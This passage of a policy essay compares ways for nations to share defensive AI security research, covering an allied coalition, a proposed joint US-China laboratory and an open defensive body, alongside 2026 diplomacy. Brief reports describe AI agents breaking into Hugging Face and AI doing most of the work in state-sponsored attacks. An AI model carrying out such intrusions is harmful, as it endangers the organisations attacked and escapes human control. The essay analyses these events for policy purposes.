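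Members of such a coalition are also subject to the decisions of the government that hosts it. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to both models, and the company withdrew Fable from public use. By mid-July the government had lifted the restriction on Fable but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. Such an order affects allies as well as rivals. A British hospital that relied on one of these models for its security would have had no say in the decision.

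### A joint laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib (2025) propose making China a full partner. They argue that a race for AI supremacy is dangerous even before anyone wins it, because the side that is falling behind may attack while it still can. They don't think disarmament is the answer because, although a country that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools, giving up advanced AI would mean losing new medicines and a great deal of wealth.

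Their solution relies on software being almost free to copy. If the leader always gave its best model to the other side, neither country could get ahead, but either might secretly keep a better model for itself. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the two governments to merge a top American laboratory with a top Chinese one and put their AI investment into the merged laboratory, so that it stays ahead of every competitor. It would build one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions. The countries would also divide roughly equally the computing power for running the models, since a model is of little use without the machines to run it.

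Unlike a defensive research body, the laboratory would give both governments the strongest general AI in the world, including any ability it had to break into computers or design weapons. It would aim to keep the peace by making the two sides equal, but equal rivals may still be tempted to strike first, as the missile shield example showed. A defensive body would leave the countries unequal and try to make attacks less rewarding.

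Cheating would also be easier than Goldstein and Salib suggest. A secret national project could get ahead without matching the joint laboratory's budget, by taking the laboratory's latest model and adding a few improvements of its own. By contrast, a country that secretly improved a published air filter or a piece of hardened software would mostly make itself safer.

The proposed joint laboratory has one large advantage over a defensive body. If it worked, it would remove much of the reason to race, and it could slow down to deal with safety problems without either country falling behind. But it would need far more trust and would leave every other country dependent on the two that shared the model.

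### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The official talks were much less ambitious. MacCarthy and Schonander say the announcement of Mythos in April led to the push to restart them. After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, both governments said they would hold a dialogue on AI.

In July, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By September, the United States wanted to discuss monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI with China, according to a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post as *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. One anonymous source said Washington had suggested that American and Chinese laboratories "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks.

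This came closest to shared defence of all the proposals under discussion in 2026. A laboratory that saw someone using its model to attack power companies could warn the others, which could look for the same behaviour. But warnings go out of date quickly, and they show an attacker what the laboratory can detect. The laboratories also had little reason to trust each other. In June a White House adviser had accused China's Moonshot AI of using the output of Anthropic's Fable to train its own model. According to press reports summarised in *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026), Beijing also had other priorities, including reopening the question of American limits on chip exports.

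AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes more specific ideas published that month by two experts from a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wanted a ban on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons, protection for energy, finance and healthcare, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that both governments would mean the same thing by it. Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

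A hotline helps only if the other side answers, and Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. A research body could at least keep publishing in the meantime.

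When Trump and Xi met in Washington at the end of September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides. The Americans called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text said "AI". Neither quoted passage mentions laboratories sharing information. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

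Before the next meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would also share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) notes that the US had tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips that week. Bessent also said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

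Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither had explained how the military understanding would work. Exchanging test methods would be useful, but the governments have not agreed to develop any defences together.

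### The Shanghai and Manchester proposals

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai and presented a global action plan on AI governance. China offers cooperation, technology sharing and common rules, which appeal to countries with little AI of their own. At the 2026 conference in Shanghai, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). The action plan also calls on countries to test AI for risks and share information about threats. These measures could support defensive research, but they are not a programme for carrying it out.

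Dodge and Hochberg see the organisation as a way for Beijing to write the rules and acquire other countries' technology. Even if they are wrong about the motive, an organisation that China founded and hosts would have trouble persuading Washington to rely on its security software, and China would have the same doubts about an American one.

Britain's plan is newer. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham called on all countries to agree that people must always stay in control of AI. Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". The proposed topics are human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, but not defensive research.

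The compact may still be a better starting point than the Shanghai organisation, because the United States, China, Russia and India all belong to the G20. If governments agreed to disclose incidents, a research body could study the reports and work out how to prevent the next incident. But Britain has only announced what it wants, and Trump has been reluctant to accept new limits on AI.

### Comparing the options

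| | Allied coalition | Joint US-Chinese laboratory | Defensive body open to rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Effect on the race** | Protects members, but gives China a reason to catch up | Could end the race, unless one side cheats | Makes attacks less rewarding, but the race for better AI continues |
| **Leakage to attackers** | Small while the group is small | Severe if anyone steals the model | Attackers can read whatever it publishes |
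| **Speed** | Weeks | Probably years | Slow to set up, faster once running |
| **Political feasibility in late 2026** | Parts of it exist | Very low | Low, but it asks for fewer concessions |

A coalition's advantage in preventing leaks shrinks as it adds members. Suppose each organisation with early access has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a flaw before the fix is ready. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak is about 40 per cent. With 200, roughly the size Glasswing planned to reach in June, it is 87 per cent. The real figures depend on how careful each organisation is, but adding 150 allies may be riskier than adding one rival.

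An attacker who stole a joint laboratory's model would have the same tool as two superpowers. A defensive body would have less to steal, and its main risk would come from what it chose to publish.

The coalition can clearly move faster. Glasswing made its first large expansion eight weeks after launch, because one company could decide most things for itself. The two governments announced a dialogue on AI in May but took until late September to establish it and agree on an incident channel. An open body would also be slow to set up, because governments would have to agree on it. Once it had a budget and a scientific board that could publish without asking governments, it might work nearly as fast as a company, although it would need access to a very good model.

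The joint laboratory looks politically hopeless for now. The United States could hardly split computing power equally with China while restricting China's access to chips. MacCarthy and Schonander quote an analyst who calls even access to American models for defensive work "politically radioactive". An open body would not need to give China chips or models. It could run a model on its own computers and publish the fixes, as American software companies already do for customers in China.

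Neither the US nor the Chinese government has asked for such a body, and each has reasons to be suspicious. Trump says regulating AI would help China overtake the United States. In September, Amodei called for slower AI development, which he said would need Chinese cooperation, but he also said the US should keep restricting China's access to chips. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry responded by criticising "fearmongering", and a state newspaper called his essay a "Cold War playbook". People in Beijing may dismiss any defensive body as part of that playbook if Americans propose it alongside tighter export controls. Yet a former Chinese ambassador to Washington said that week that the need for cooperation on AI was growing.

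### Would China comply?

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China favours international agreements on AI because it intends to break them. In their view, American courts would make American companies obey the rules, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They add that China gains if everyone else slows down, because it is behind in the most advanced models and chips. They cite German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of arms control agreements. They think verification is nearly impossible for AI, because the same model can write a legal brief or plan a cyberattack, and an inspector would see no difference between the two uses.

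Dodge and Hochberg's evidence is one-sided, since it leaves out agreements that rivals mostly kept. But their worry about verification is reasonable, and China does use AI for spying. They cite Anthropic's finding that a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's tools against about 30 targets, with the AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. About four of the attempts succeeded.

Most of this is an argument against limits on AI, and a defensive research body would not impose any. If it publishes a way to protect power stations, American power companies are safer whether or not China keeps its promises. If China ignores the design, its own power stations stay exposed. The harder an agreement is to verify, the more useful a defence that works without one becomes. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du make a similar point about cooperation on AI safety in general in *The US and China cannot slow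 the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026). They say the United States can benefit from cooperating without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down, because both countries want to contain AI incidents before they spread through shared software.

Some of the sceptics' objections still hold. Dodge and Hochberg, like Fuhrmann, point out that civilian nuclear aid sometimes helped countries build weapons. Defensive research could also spread useful skills, which is RAND's main worry about working with China. A Chinese member could slow the body down by objecting to projects or demanding repeated reviews, and so could an American member that wanted to protect its own stock of secret flaws. This is another reason to deny governments a veto.

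The reply also applies only to published work. The body would still have to trust members to report the flaws they found, and it could not check what they were building in secret.

### Open results, early access for some

The choice between a coalition and an open body is less stark if different groups can have different kinds of access. Zelikow and colleagues propose an inner circle and two outer ones. Their design could be much more useful to rivals if the coalition had to share finished defences as well as guidance and standards.

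The most dangerous work would stay in national programmes or the coalition, since an international body should not be training models to cause harm. When this work led to a defence that was safe to share, the coalition would pass it to the research body to test and publish. Without a deadline, though, officials could keep delaying on security grounds. Many security researchers give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and governments could accept a similar limit. Someone other than the coalition should decide any exceptions.

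Early access should depend on what an organisation needs to do with the information. If three companies maintain a program, only those three need to know about a flaw before the fix is ready. If each carries the 1 per cent risk of a leak assumed above, the total risk is about 3 per cent. Outsiders would also have less reason to complain than if access went to a list of allies, because a Chinese company that maintained the program would be told too. American companies would still get early access more often, because they maintain more of the world's important software.

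There is less reason to give anyone early access to a vaccine or an air filter. A government that gets a filter design a month early gains little, but other governments will wonder why they had to wait.

China and the United States could start with something much smaller than joint membership. MacCarthy and Schonander propose a regular dialogue between technical experts, in which neither side makes concessions in return for the other's. They warn that a 2024 meeting in Geneva went badly because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. The experts could begin with agreed procedures, which Bucknall and colleagues consider relatively safe to share. If that went well, they could choose a few open-source programs that hospitals or power companies in both countries use, and repair them together. Jiang's list of infrastructure that AI should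 never attack would be a sensible place to look for candidates.

Other countries could also begin without the United States and China. Britain, Brazil and Singapore, for example, could found the body, publish everything it produced and leave places open for the two rivals. They could search open-source software for flaws without anyone's permission, using AI models that Chinese companies let anyone download. They would probably find fewer flaws than Glasswing's partners and have less money to fix them. But the two rivals could use the results for a few years before deciding whether to join.
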